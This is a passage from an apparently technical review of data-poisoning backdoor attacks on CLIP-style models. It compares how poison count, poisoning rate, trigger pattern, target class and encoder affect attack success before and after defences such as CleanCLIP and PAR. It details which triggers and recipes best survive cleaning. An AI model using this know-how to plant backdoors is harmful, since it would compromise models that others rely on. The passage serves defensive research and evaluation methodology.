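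Yao and colleagues cite this work for the hypothesis that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs. The results with 300 poisoned pairs support this, but those with 75 do not, because 75 pairs should work equally well in a dataset of any size if only the number mattered. All the results would fit a minimum poisoning rate of slightly under 0.01%, since models with 300 poisoned pairs never fell below that rate, and the attack weakened when models with 75 did. Training on 10 million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, would help distinguish the two explanations.

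Such a minimum rate can't hold for every recipe, because Bansal and colleagues reached an ASR of 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs, only 0.0025% of their dataset. They also varied the dataset size with 1,500 poisoned pairs, and measured an ASR of 99.73% for 500,000 training pairs, 98.85% for 1.5 million and 99.94% for 3 million. This comparison adds little, because 75 pairs were nearly enough in the largest dataset, so 1,500 were far more than the attack needed at any size. The small dip at 1.5 million may well be chance.

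In 2025, Yao and colleagues kept the poisoning rate fixed and enlarged the dataset, so the number of poisoned examples grew too. The success of their text attacks rose quickly and then levelled off. If the poisoning rate alone decided the outcome, success should have stayed flat. The growing number of poisoned examples is a more likely reason for the rise than the extra updates and better model that come with a larger dataset, because Carlini and Terzis saw no such rise when they added clean data to a fixed 300 poisoned pairs.

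A comparison within the paper by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their undefended model trained with 150 poisoned pairs among 1 million had about twice the ASR of the one trained with 90 among 100,000, although its poisoning rate was only a sixth as high. This is weak evidence because the number of epochs and the batch size also changed. They seem to have expected the rate to matter, since they write that attacks succeed more often on their 1 million pairs than on the full 3 million.

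*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. In its experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Even the same count at the same rate can give different results on different data. Yao and colleagues needed 50 to 75 poisoned pairs on CC3M to bring Hit@5 and Hit@10 above 80%. On an equally large sample of YFCC, another collection of captioned images, they needed 75 for the word trigger and 250 for the sentence trigger. They attributed the difference to YFCC's noisier captions. Carlini and Terzis saw something similar when they tried to make a model misclassify one particular image. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in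 CC3M succeeded 40% of the time, but 15 among 15 million from YFCC, five times the count at the same rate, succeeded only 20% of the time.

For training from scratch, the number of poisoned examples seems to be a better single figure to report than the poisoning rate, because it predicts the ASR over a wide range of dataset sizes. Papers should also report the number of training pairs, so that readers can calculate the rate. The rate alone can leave the number of poisoned examples uncertain, as it does for the reduced copy of CC3M that Huang and colleagues used.

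### Comparing exposure across recipes

Neither number carries over well from training from scratch to fine-tuning. The table below lists eight experiments with patch triggers in order of ASR, along with the two measures of exposure from above. All eight used a ResNet-50 image encoder.

| Experiment | Poison count | Rate | Presentations | Update steps | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 100,000 pairs | 90 | 0.09% | 2,700 | 12,000 | 37.5% or 42.3% |
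| Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 0.01% | 9,000 | 88,000 | About 50% |
| Yang and colleagues, 1 million pairs | 150 | 0.015% | 3,600 | 47,000 | 78% |
| Singh and colleagues, fine-tuning | 200 | 0.05% | 1,000 | 7,800 | 92% |
| Bansal and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1,500 | 0.3% | 7,500 | Batch size not stated | 94.6% |
| Bansal and colleagues, from scratch | 75 | 0.0025% | 4,800 | 1,500,000 | 95.26% |
| Bansal and colleagues, from scratch | 300 | 0.01% | 19,200 | 1,500,000 | 98.1% |
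| Singh and colleagues, fine-tuning | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10,000 | 7,800 | 99.8% |

None of the four measures rises steadily with the ASR. Bansal and colleagues needed 1,500 poisoned pairs in fine-tuning to get about the same ASR as with 75 when training from scratch, which is 20 times as many pairs and 120 times the poisoning rate. This is probably because their fine-tuning used a very low learning rate, which changed an already well-trained model only slightly.

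Singh and colleagues reached a similar ASR in fine-tuning with 1,000 presentations instead of 7,500. Their learning rate was ten times as high, so each presentation could move the weights further. Their patch also had stripes instead of noise and may have been easier to learn. Presentation counts are not directly comparable when learning rates differ.

Presentations of a poisoned pair are also unlikely to have equal effects within a single run. Yao and colleagues tracked their text attacks over ten epochs of training on CC3M. Both backdoors passed 40% on Hit@1, the strictest version of their retrieval measure, within the first two or three epochs. This is the most direct evidence here on repeating the same poisoned pairs, and it suggests that the early repetitions produce much of the effect. Yang and colleagues say that more training makes a model easier to poison and give this as one reason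 for stopping at 24 epochs, but they do not report a comparison.

### How count and rate affect cleaning

The poison count matters more after cleaning than before it. Bansal and colleagues applied CleanCLIP, with 100,000 clean pairs, to the models from both of their sweeps. As the previous section explained, they appear to have mixed two weights for the second loss. The table below uses the results for a weight of 8 where the paper makes them identifiable:

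| Poison count | Training pairs | Rate | ASR before cleaning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95.26% | 2.38% |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98.1% | 3.66% |
| 1,500 | 3 million | 0.05% | 99.94% | 7.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5 million | 0.1% | 98.85% | 10.91% (weight unclear) |
| 1,500 | 500,000 | 0.3% | 99.73% | 14% (24.66% with a weight of 1) |

Before cleaning, the five models' ASRs are within five percentage points of each other. After cleaning, the highest ASR is about six times the lowest. An ASR of 98% or 99% before cleaning is therefore a poor indicator of how hard a backdoor will be to remove.

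The last three rows have the same poison count, so the count can't explain the differences between them. Bansal and colleagues attribute the differences to the poisoning rate, and the results are consistent with that. Reducing the count from 1,500 to 300 in the full dataset cuts the rate by a factor of five, and keeping 1,500 while growing the dataset from 500,000 to 3 million pairs cuts it by a factor of six. Each change roughly halves the remaining ASR. However, each figure comes from a single model, and the models trained on less data also had fewer updates and fewer clean examples, either of which could affect cleaning.

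The effect of the number of poisoned examples depends on the defence. Bansal and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoders of the same models on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images. This lowered the attack success rate to 0.24% or less in every case, with no clear trend in either sweep.

Singh and colleagues found that more poisoned examples made cleaning harder for both CleanCLIP and their own method, PAR. At their default of 2,000 poisoned pairs, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 62.3% for the striped patch and PAR left 42.4%. With 1,000 pairs, the figures were 40% and 19%. PAR led by about 20 percentage points in both cases and beat CleanCLIP at every poisoning rate they tested. But comparing scores across settings can easily mislead, because CleanCLIP with 1,000 poisoned pairs has a slightly lower ASR than PAR with 2,000.

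Methods that search the training data for poison have a more direct reason to depend on the rate. Huang and colleagues take random batches of training images and look for those whose embeddings are unusually far from their nearest neighbours. At a rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one there, so its neighbours are clean images and it stands out. As the rate rises, the batch contains more images with the same trigger, which lie close together, so the distances shrink. The method still worked at rates of up to 10% in their tests. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs produced an equally strong backdoor in 50,000 training pairs and in 3 million. A random batch of 1,024 would contain about six poisoned pairs on average in the smaller dataset, while only about one batch in ten would contain any in the larger.

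## What happens when the trigger, target or encoder is changed

Researchers test the effect of the trigger, target class or encoder by changing one of them and keeping the rest of the recipe fixed, since these can't be raised step by step like a poison count or poisoning rate. In most of these experiments, the change barely affects the poisoned model's ASR but greatly affects its ASR after cleaning.

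### Patch size and placement

Carlini and Terzis tested several patch sizes with 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, training eight models for each size. They again measured the z-score instead of the ASR. A 4×4 patch, which covers only 0.03% of a 224×224 image, produced a working backdoor, but a 2×2 patch did not. The z-score was significantly higher at 16×16. Larger patches did not raise it further, and a 32×32 patch may have lowered it. The usual 16×16 patch therefore seems to be about as effective as a plain patch can be, at least with 75 poisoned pairs.

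The plateau could lie elsewhere with more poisoned pairs, because the number of pairs also changed which trigger placement worked better. A fixed corner was better below about 300 pairs, and random positions were better above that. Carlini and Terzis had expected the fixed corner to work better at every number of pairs, since a pattern that never moves should be easier to learn. Testing with only 75 pairs would have confirmed this expectation, even though it was wrong at 1,500.

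The patch's position in the test images also affects the results. Models trained with the patch in one corner had a lower z-score when the test patches were elsewhere, while models trained with random positions did equally well with either kind of test image. An ASR for a fixed patch is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the patch's position during testing.

### Stripes, triangles and text instead of noise

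In the most informative trigger swap, Singh and colleagues poisoned OpenAI's ResNet-50 model with "banana" as the target and changed only the trigger between runs. In the patch attack, they replaced random noise with coloured stripes. In the blended attack, they replaced the noise with stripes, low-contrast triangles or the word "Watermarked" in red. They then cleaned every model with the same CleanCLIP settings, which they had chosen using the striped patch.

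The table shows the ASR on ImageNet. The blend weight is the share of each affected pixel that comes from the trigger.

| Trigger (ResNet-50) | Blend weight | Before cleaning | After RoCLIP | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | – | 99.2% | 75.1% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | – | 99.8% | 82.0% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Blended noise | 0.2 | 99.4% | 1.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
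| Blended stripes | 0.03 | 95.6% | 7.0% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 0.15 | 85.7% | 37.1% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Blended text | 0.5 | 95.6% | 59.1% | 42.4% | 18.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | – | 99.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Before cleaning, the noise patch and the striped patch are almost equally effective. After CleanCLIP, the noise patch works on 14.5% of images and the striped patch on 62.3%. The gap is nearly as large in the blended attack, at 19.5% for noise and 61.8% for stripes. The average attack success rate after CleanCLIP is 11% for the older triggers (the noise patch, blended noise and the warp) and 54% for the four structured triggers, so testing only the older ones would make the defence look far better.

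The patch comparison is the cleaner of the two because only the pattern inside the square changes. In the blended attack, the weight changes too. At a weight of 0.03, the stripes can shift a colour value by at most about 8 levels out of 255. Singh and colleagues kept the weight this low because a higher weight would make the stripes more visible. Surprisingly, this faint pattern was harder to remove than noise at almost seven times the weight, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the pattern from that of its strength. The triangles also produced a weaker backdoor to begin with, so the 48.7% that remains is more than half of the original ASR.

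### Do the defence's augmentations explain the difference?

CleanCLIP's second loss trains the model to match images with copies distorted by AutoAugment. Singh and colleagues suggest that CleanCLIP removes noise triggers because these distortions resemble them. Stripes, triangles and letters are unlike any of the distortions and remain in the copies, so the matching does not train the model to ignore these triggers.

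To test this, they added the stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations. The ASR for blended stripes after cleaning fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, with no loss of clean accuracy. This makes sense because, when the altered copy carries the trigger, the loss pulls the embeddings of the triggered and untriggered images together, which undoes the backdoor. The benefit did not carry over to the text trigger, whose ASR fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. Singh and colleagues conclude that defenders can't fix CleanCLIP this way, because in practice they don't know the trigger and can't add every possible pattern.

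The test shows that an augmentation matching the trigger is enough to remove it, but not that noise triggers disappear for the same reason. Testing that would require removing the noise-like distortions from CleanCLIP and checking whether noise triggers then survive. It is unclear which distortions those would be, because the operations in the original AutoAugment are mostly rotations, shears and changes of colour and contrast, and none of them adds random noise.

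Some of the other results also fit the hypothesis poorly:

- PAR does not use strong augmentations, but it too left a much higher ASR for the striped patch than for the noise patch. Noise triggers may simply be easier for any further training to erase.
- PAR does use two mild augmentations, Gaussian noise and the removal of a small patch. With patch removal alone, it left an ASR of 18.7% for blended stripes, compared with 0.1% when it used both. Noise in the augmentations evidently helped against a trigger that does not look like noise.
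- RoCLIP, which according to Singh and colleagues uses the same distortions as CleanCLIP, left 75.1% for the noise patch but only 7.0% for blended stripes. Whether the trigger was a patch seems to have mattered more here than whether it was structured. RoCLIP also trains on poisoned data, however, so the comparison with CleanCLIP is a loose one.

*BadCLIP++*, from a different group, compares CleanCLIP with ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs. Both use the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, so the comparison isolates the effect of CleanCLIP's second loss. One of the triggers is SIG, a pattern of stripes that follows a sine wave.

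| Trigger | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 64.5% | 17.1% |
| Blended noise | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| SIG stripes | 80.4% | 30.9% |

The stripes again survived better than noise, which supports the main finding. But the second loss still removed more than half of the ASR that remained after ordinary fine-tuning, so it has some effect on regular patterns. The ASR after ordinary fine-tuning was also higher for the stripes than for noise, which suggests that stripes are harder to erase even without augmentation. These results therefore support the claim that structured triggers survive CleanCLIP better, but give less support to the explanation for it.

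### Changing the encoder

Singh and colleagues repeated most of the experiment with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, using the same poisoning recipe and the same cleaning settings.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, before cleaning | ViT-B/32, after CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, after PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 14.5% | 89.9% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 99.1% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
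| Blended noise | 19.5% | 50.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Blended stripes | 61.8% | 99.8% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
| Blended triangles | 48.7% | 99.7% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Blended text | 42.4% | 99.8% | 62.9% | 37.3% |

The ranking of the triggers changes when ViT-B/32 replaces ResNet-50. Blended stripes fall from 61.8% to 15.2%, while triangles rise from 48.7% to 91.4%. The striped patch and the blended stripes are nearly equal on ResNet-50 but more than 70 percentage points apart on ViT-B/32. Someone who tested only blended stripes would conclude that the transformer is easier to clean than ResNet-50, while someone who tested only triangles would conclude that it is harder.

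Singh and colleagues do not explain the reversal. They chose the cleaning settings on ResNet-50, and those settings may suit the transformer less well. But a general mismatch would not explain why one trigger became easier to remove and another harder.

On both encoders, every structured trigger had a higher ASR after CleanCLIP than either noise trigger. For blended noise on ViT-B/32, this is partly because the attack worked on only about 51% of images before cleaning. Its drop to 0.1% is therefore weaker evidence that CleanCLIP works than a drop from 99% would be.

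This order did not hold on two other models, ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder, and SigLIP, a CLIP-like model with a different training loss. After CleanCLIP, the ASR of the striped patch was 84.5% on ViT-L/14 and 56.8% on SigLIP, while that of the text trigger was 83.4% and 87.6%. The striped patch was harder to remove than text on ResNet-50, but about equally hard on ViT-L/14 and much easier on SigLIP. The ViT-L/14 result does not isolate the effect of the encoder, because much of the poisoning recipe also changed.

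The ranking of the two defences was more stable. PAR's ASR on ImageNet was no higher than CleanCLIP's for any of these triggers and encoders. But the gap ranged from zero for the warp on ResNet-50 to 84.5 percentage points for the striped patch on ViT-L/14, so a single figure for PAR's advantage would mean very little.

It is also unclear whether larger models are easier to backdoor. Carlini and Terzis found that they were when trained from scratch. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters, worked on some models with 5 million and worked reliably at 30 million. But Singh and colleagues had to poison ViT-L/14 for longer than the smaller encoders to get a comparable ASR. These results may not conflict, because Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on a huge dataset and used larger images for ViT-L/14.

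Hu and colleagues reported an ASR of 100% on all four vision transformers they compared. Since "airplane" was again both the trigger concept and the target class, the result can't show that the encoder makes no difference.

### Changing the target class

Singh and colleagues also kept the striped patch and ResNet-50 and changed the target.

| Target class | Before cleaning | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
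|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Refrigerator | 99.2% | 37.7% | 34.4% |
| Strawberry | 99.2% | 72.9% | 28.8% |

The three backdoors look the same before cleaning, but CleanCLIP left almost twice the ASR for "strawberry" as for "refrigerator". PAR did best on "strawberry", the class that was hardest for CleanCLIP. It left an ASR 44 percentage points lower than CleanCLIP's for "strawberry" but only about three points lower for "refrigerator", and the smaller difference could be chance given how much PAR's results vary between runs.

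Changing the target class moved CleanCLIP's result by up to 35 percentage points. In the published comparison of CleanCLIP and EftCLIP, which used two different targets, the gap is only about three points. Papers should therefore not compare defences across targets. Three classes are too few to tell what makes a target hard to remove.

The target also determines which tests are possible, because a class that can be scored on ImageNet may be impossible to score on another dataset. Singh and colleagues also measured the attack on image-to-text retrieval, using 5,000 images and their captions from the COCO dataset. In this test, the attack succeeds if a caption about the target is among the five best matches for a triggered image. They could not calculate an ASR for "strawberry" because no caption in their sample mentions strawberries, though "banana" and "refrigerator" do appear.

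### When a new trigger also means a new attacker

To use a noise or stripe trigger, an attacker only has to get some doctored pairs into the training data. Optimised triggers such as Liang-BadCLIP also require access to a model. Singh and colleagues call the first kind of attack black-box and the second grey-box. An optimised trigger and a fixed patch therefore differ in both the pattern and the attacker's knowledge.

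Researchers do not always agree about what an attack requires. Singh and colleagues class the warping attack WaNet as grey-box, while *BadCLIP++* lists it as needing no internal information. *BadCLIP++* also lists Liang-BadCLIP as independent of the training process, but Singh and colleagues note that it comes with its own training setup. Because such labels can differ between papers, each paper also needs to state exactly what the attacker could see and control in the experiment.

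More knowledge can make a backdoor much more persistent. In the experiments in *BadCLIP++*, CleanCLIP left an ASR of 17.1% for the noise patch, 89.6% for Liang-BadCLIP and 99.98% for BadCLIP++ itself. It would be tempting to attribute the whole difference to better triggers, but the paper's own ablation, which adds the parts of the attack one by one, shows otherwise:

| Version of the attack | Before cleaning | After CleanCLIP |
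|---|---|---|
| Liang-BadCLIP | 98.8% | 89.6% |
| With less conspicuous captions | 63.2% | 24.0% |
| With a better optimised trigger as well | 91.8% | 66.2% |
| With selected images as well | 98.9% | 81.1% |
| With an extra loss during poisoning as well | 99.99% | 99.98% |

The last step raises the ASR after cleaning by almost 19 percentage points, but only an attacker who runs the training can use it. In the second row, the attacker inserts a phrase about the target into each image's original caption instead of replacing the whole caption. This change alone cut the ASR before cleaning by more than a third, which fits the earlier suspicion that captions explain much of the disagreement over 300 poisoned pairs.

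An attacker does not always need extra knowledge to make a backdoor persistent. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, which used different cleaning settings, a striped patch that anyone could draw survived CleanCLIP better than the Liang-BadCLIP trigger, which is computed with the help of the model. After cleaning, the attack success rate on ResNet-50 was 62.3% for the striped patch and 40.1% for Liang-BadCLIP. On ViT-B/32, the figures were 86.8% and 19.6%. The drop for Liang-BadCLIP between the two encoders cannot be attributed to the encoder alone, because the poisoned models were made differently. For ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues used the poisoned model that Liang and colleagues had released. For ViT-B/32, they computed a new trigger and poisoned the model with their own recipe.

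The attacker may also not need access to the exact model under attack. In one *BadCLIP++* test, the attacker prepared the poison using ResNet-50 and then used it on other models without further optimisation. On ViT-B/32, the ASR was 98.7% for BadCLIP++ and 89.3% for Liang-BadCLIP, but only 0.05% for the noise patch. These figures come from a new classifier trained on the model's embeddings, not from zero-shot classification. The noise patch scored just 0.19% in such a test even on ResNet-50, so its failure has little to do with the change of encoder. Singh and colleagues measured 89.9% for a noise patch on ViT-B/32 with zero-shot classification. The transfer of the optimised triggers still matters because an attacker could compute them on a public model and use them against a private one.

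Concept triggers, which are already in the picture, differ from patches even more. Hu and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the data and the training. On CIFAR-100, their attack still had an ASR of 90.8% after fine-tuning on clean data, while the seven attacks with added triggers had at most 1.3%. They attribute this to the lack of an external mark in their images, since many defences look for such a mark or try to disrupt it.

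But a patch attack has to work on any image to which the attacker adds the patch, and experimenters usually test it that way, while a concept attack only has to work on images that strongly show the concept. Those images are often a small part of the dataset, and the attacker can't activate the attack on any other image without changing what the image shows. Hu and colleagues also appear to have used their most successful concept on each dataset for the comparison, since the ASRs without a defence, 96.4% on CIFAR-100 and 93.6% on Tiny ImageNet, are the highest in their lists of concepts. The results show that defences designed for added marks can miss other kinds of trigger, but they give little evidence about whether a concept is a better trigger than a patch.

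### Should everyone use the same triggers?

These results clearly support using a standard set of triggers. Changing the trigger moved CleanCLIP's ASR by up to 62 percentage points on ResNet-50 and up to 91 on ViT-B/32. If two papers use different triggers, a 20-point difference between their defences could easily come from the triggers alone. A standard set would need to fix the patterns, blend weights and positions, because names such as "patch" and "blended" do not fully specify them. It would also need to state what the attacker knows and require separate results for each trigger, since an average depends on how many easy triggers the set contains.

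A paper that tests many kinds of trigger needs to report new measurements for each. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, cover seven kinds, including patches, printed objects and words written in the image. They state that they poisoned a ViT-B/16 encoder by modifying 10% of the training images. Yet their ImageNet results for printed objects include an ASR of 99.8% before cleaning, 62.3% after CleanCLIP and 42.4% after PAR, and a clean accuracy of 57.6% before cleaning. All four values are identical to those that Singh and colleagues published for the striped patch on ResNet-50.

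Several of the results for blended triggers and BadCLIP also match. The 57.6% figure would also be oddly low for the dataset they describe, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily recognised classes, as their models reach about 90% on STL-10, which has ten classes too. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy probably reused the earlier figures, so these rows should not count as independent evidence that printed objects survive cleaning or that the results hold for another encoder.

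The main objection to a standard set is that researchers would design their defences to pass it. The experiment with stripes in the augmentations shows how easily this could happen. If the set included blended stripes but not text, the modified CleanCLIP would look like a solution, with an ASR of 0.1%, even though the text trigger would still work on more than a third of images. Researchers could produce the same effect without cheating if they chose settings by their results on the standard triggers. Singh and colleagues describe their patterns as a very small subset of the possible ones.

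Researchers could still use a fixed set to compare results between papers if they also tested each defence on triggers not used to design it. Singh and colleagues partly did this with PAR. They chose its main setting using the striped patch on ResNet-50, then kept that setting for all the other triggers and for ViT-B/32. This tuning does not seem to have specialised PAR to the striped patch, which was the trigger it removed least well on both encoders.

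## What happens when a baseline defence is tuned again

Changing a cleaning method's settings, such as its learning rate, can alter the result as much as changing the trigger. Researchers measure this effect by cleaning copies of one poisoned model with the same method and varying only the settings. Singh and colleagues did this with CleanCLIP, the usual baseline, before comparing it with their own method, PAR. With their settings, CleanCLIP reduced the attack success rate of Liang-BadCLIP to 40.1%, whereas the Liang-BadCLIP paper had reported 89.6% after CleanCLIP.

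### How CleanCLIP works

CleanCLIP combines CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss with a self-supervised one, which takes its matches from the data itself: an image should match a distorted copy of itself, and a caption should match a reworded copy. If Ĩ_j and T̃_j are the embeddings of these copies, the self-supervised loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

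It has the same form as the contrastive loss, but it never compares an image with a caption. CleanCLIP adds the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$$

Here λ is the weight of the self-supervised loss, which Bansal and colleagues normally set to 1. They distort the images with AutoAugment and the captions with EDA, which replaces, inserts, swaps and deletes words.

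The clean pairs contain no triggers, so neither loss penalises the backdoor directly. The idea is that a model that has to organise images by their own content will lose the false link between the trigger and the target's captions. To find out whether CleanCLIP needs both losses, Bansal and colleagues also tried each one alone on a model trained from scratch with the noise patch:

| Cleaning loss | Clean accuracy | ASR |
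|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| Contrastive only | 18.49% | 99.8% |
| Self-supervised only | 13.05% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% |

The contrastive loss preserved both the accuracy and the backdoor. The self-supervised loss removed the backdoor but reduced accuracy by almost a third, because it did not keep the images aligned with their captions.

The embeddings changed in a similar way. In slides about CleanCLIP, Bansal and colleagues report distances between the embeddings of images and their triggered copies. These distances correspond to a cosine similarity that rose from 0.19 to only 0.21 after contrastive training alone, but to about 0.72 after CleanCLIP.

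### How PAR works

PAR keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model to measure how far it has pushed the embeddings away from their poisoned values. For a batch of N clean images, the distance is:

$$S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{P}\rVert^2=2-\frac{2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(I_j,I_j^{P})$$

I_j is the current embedding of an image and I_j^P its embedding in the frozen copy. PAR calculates S_T for the captions in the same way, then combines the two distances with the contrastive loss:

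$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big([S_I\le\delta]\,S_I+[S_T\le\delta]\,S_T\Big)$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. While a distance is below the threshold δ, increasing it lowers the loss, so training moves the model away from its poisoned state. Above the threshold, that term is zero and only the contrastive loss remains, which restores the match between images and captions. If the distance falls below δ in a later batch, the term applies again.

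Singh and colleagues set δ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about −0.08, so the new embeddings have to end up at slightly more than a right angle to the old ones. In a run on the text trigger, the contrastive loss rose sharply and then fell, while the ASR dropped during the push and kept dropping afterwards.

This loss does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. If training rotated all image and caption embeddings together, they could move past the threshold while every similarity between an image and a caption stayed the same, including those that make the backdoor work. Singh and colleagues assume that a large enough perturbation will destroy the link, and their experiments mostly support this assumption.

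### A small change in the learning rate

Before the main comparison, Singh and colleagues tried five settings of CleanCLIP on a ResNet-50 model with the striped patch, using 250,000 clean pairs each time. The poisoned model started with a clean accuracy of 57.6% and an ASR of 99.8%.

| Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 5 | 256 | 55.5% | 89.1% |
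| 0.00002 | 5 | 512 | 54.6% | 79.3% |
| 0.00002 | 5 | 256 | 53.0% | 62.3% |
| 0.00003 | 5 | 256 | 49.8% | 16.8% |
| 0.00002 | 10 | 256 | 49.7% | 33.0% |

Tripling the learning rate cut the ASR by 72 percentage points and the clean accuracy by about six. Larger batches, which mean fewer updates, had the opposite effect. In general, the more a setting changed the model, the more it reduced both ASR and clean accuracy. The exception is the last row, where ten epochs at 0.00002 gave a higher ASR and a marginally lower accuracy than five epochs at 0.00003, so there is no reason to choose the ten-epoch setting.

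Singh and colleagues chose the third row as a compromise and used it for most of their CleanCLIP results. All the ASRs after CleanCLIP on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 in the previous section therefore depend on this choice.

The sweep does not include the original recipe, which uses the same learning rate as the first row but a batch size of 64 and ten epochs. On 250,000 pairs, that recipe would take about 39,000 updates, at least eight times as many as in the first row. The 89.1% is therefore not an estimate of what the original settings would have achieved.

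Two experiments with a noise patch in OpenAI's ResNet-50 ended with similar ASRs, 17% in Bansal and colleagues' and 14.5% in Singh and colleagues', but clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the first (from 58.4% to 57%) and by 4.5 points in the second (from 57.5% to 53%). Bansal and colleagues cleaned the model with a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the rate Singh and colleagues used, so stronger cleaning may have offset a stronger backdoor in the second experiment.

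### The same attack at 89.6% and 40.1%

The clearest evidence on the effect of tuning comes from Liang-BadCLIP on ResNet-50. Liang and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP themselves and reported how well their attack survived it. Singh and colleagues cleaned the released model with settings they had chosen on the striped patch.

| Cleaning run | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 98.8% |
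| CleanCLIP, run by the attack's authors | 54.0% | 89.6% |
| CleanCLIP, run by Singh and colleagues | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| PAR | 53.4% | 30.4% |

Both CleanCLIP runs use the same attack and defence, and their accuracies differ by only 0.2 points. A greater loss of accuracy therefore can't explain the gap of almost 50 points in attack success rate, which came from poor settings in the first run.

If Singh and colleagues had copied CleanCLIP's published 89.6% into their table, PAR would have appeared to beat it by 59 points. PAR leads the better-tuned CleanCLIP by about 10 points, so more than four fifths of the apparent advantage would have come from CleanCLIP's settings.

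The lower figure is more credible because of the two groups' incentives. An attack looks stronger when defences do badly against it, so researchers presenting an attack have little reason to keep tuning a defence once it fails. Singh and colleagues were promoting PAR, a rival to CleanCLIP, and a better CleanCLIP result only made PAR look less impressive. They did not choose their CleanCLIP settings for this attack, so CleanCLIP might do better still with settings that were.

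The 2026 paper on BadCLIP++ still gives the older figure of 89.6% for Liang-BadCLIP after CleanCLIP. Its comparison of the two attacks may therefore reflect how well each survives a badly tuned defence.

### Does the self-supervised loss do the cleaning?

Bansal and Singh's groups disagree about why CleanCLIP works. Bansal and colleagues varied λ from 0.5 to 8 with everything else fixed. ASR fell with every increase while clean accuracy hardly changed, so they concluded that the self-supervised loss neutralises the backdoor. Singh and colleagues raised λ as high as 1,000 and found that clean accuracy fell but ASR stayed roughly constant. They concluded that CleanCLIP cleans only by damaging the original model, which happens when the learning rate is high enough.

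The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Bansal and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Blended noise | Striped patch |
| Poisoned model | Trained from scratch on 3 million pairs | OpenAI's ResNet-50, poisoned by fine-tuning |
| Clean pairs | 100,000 | 250,000 by default |
| Values of λ | 0.5 to 8 | Up to 1,000 |

The range of λ probably doesn't matter much. CleanCLIP uses the optimiser AdamW, which scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a huge λ changes the direction of the updates more than their size. At λ = 1,000, CleanCLIP trains almost entirely on the self-supervised loss. In the earlier test of each loss, training on that loss alone brought the ASR of a noise patch below 1%, but a different backdoor survived at this extreme.

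The trigger is a likely reason. Adding stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations had almost eliminated the blended-stripes backdoor. Since only the augmentations changed, the extra cleaning must have come from the self-supervised loss. The claim that CleanCLIP's cleaning is not due to its loss is therefore too broad, although it may hold for triggers that the augmentations do not cover.

A larger sweep also suggests that the learning rate is not the full explanation. Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, cleaned models with the contrastive loss, the self-supervised loss and both, trying as many as 14 learning rates in some experiments. When the models had been trained from scratch with the contrastive loss and backdoored with a noise patch, cleaning with either loss alone reduced the ASR only with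 a significant drop in accuracy. Using both reduced the ASR without a significant drop. If a high learning rate were all that mattered, the contrastive loss alone should have worked as well as the two together.

The starting model could still be part of the reason. A direct test would use each trigger, a noise patch and a striped patch, in both a model poisoned from scratch and one poisoned by fine-tuning. The experimenter would clean all four models with the same data and learning rates while varying λ, including λ = 0. If a higher λ helped against noise in both kinds of model but against stripes in neither, the trigger would explain the disagreement. If it helped only in the models trained from scratch, the starting model would explain it. Both groups have released models, so most of the work might be cleaning runs, which take much less compute than training from scratch.

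### How the original training affects cleaning

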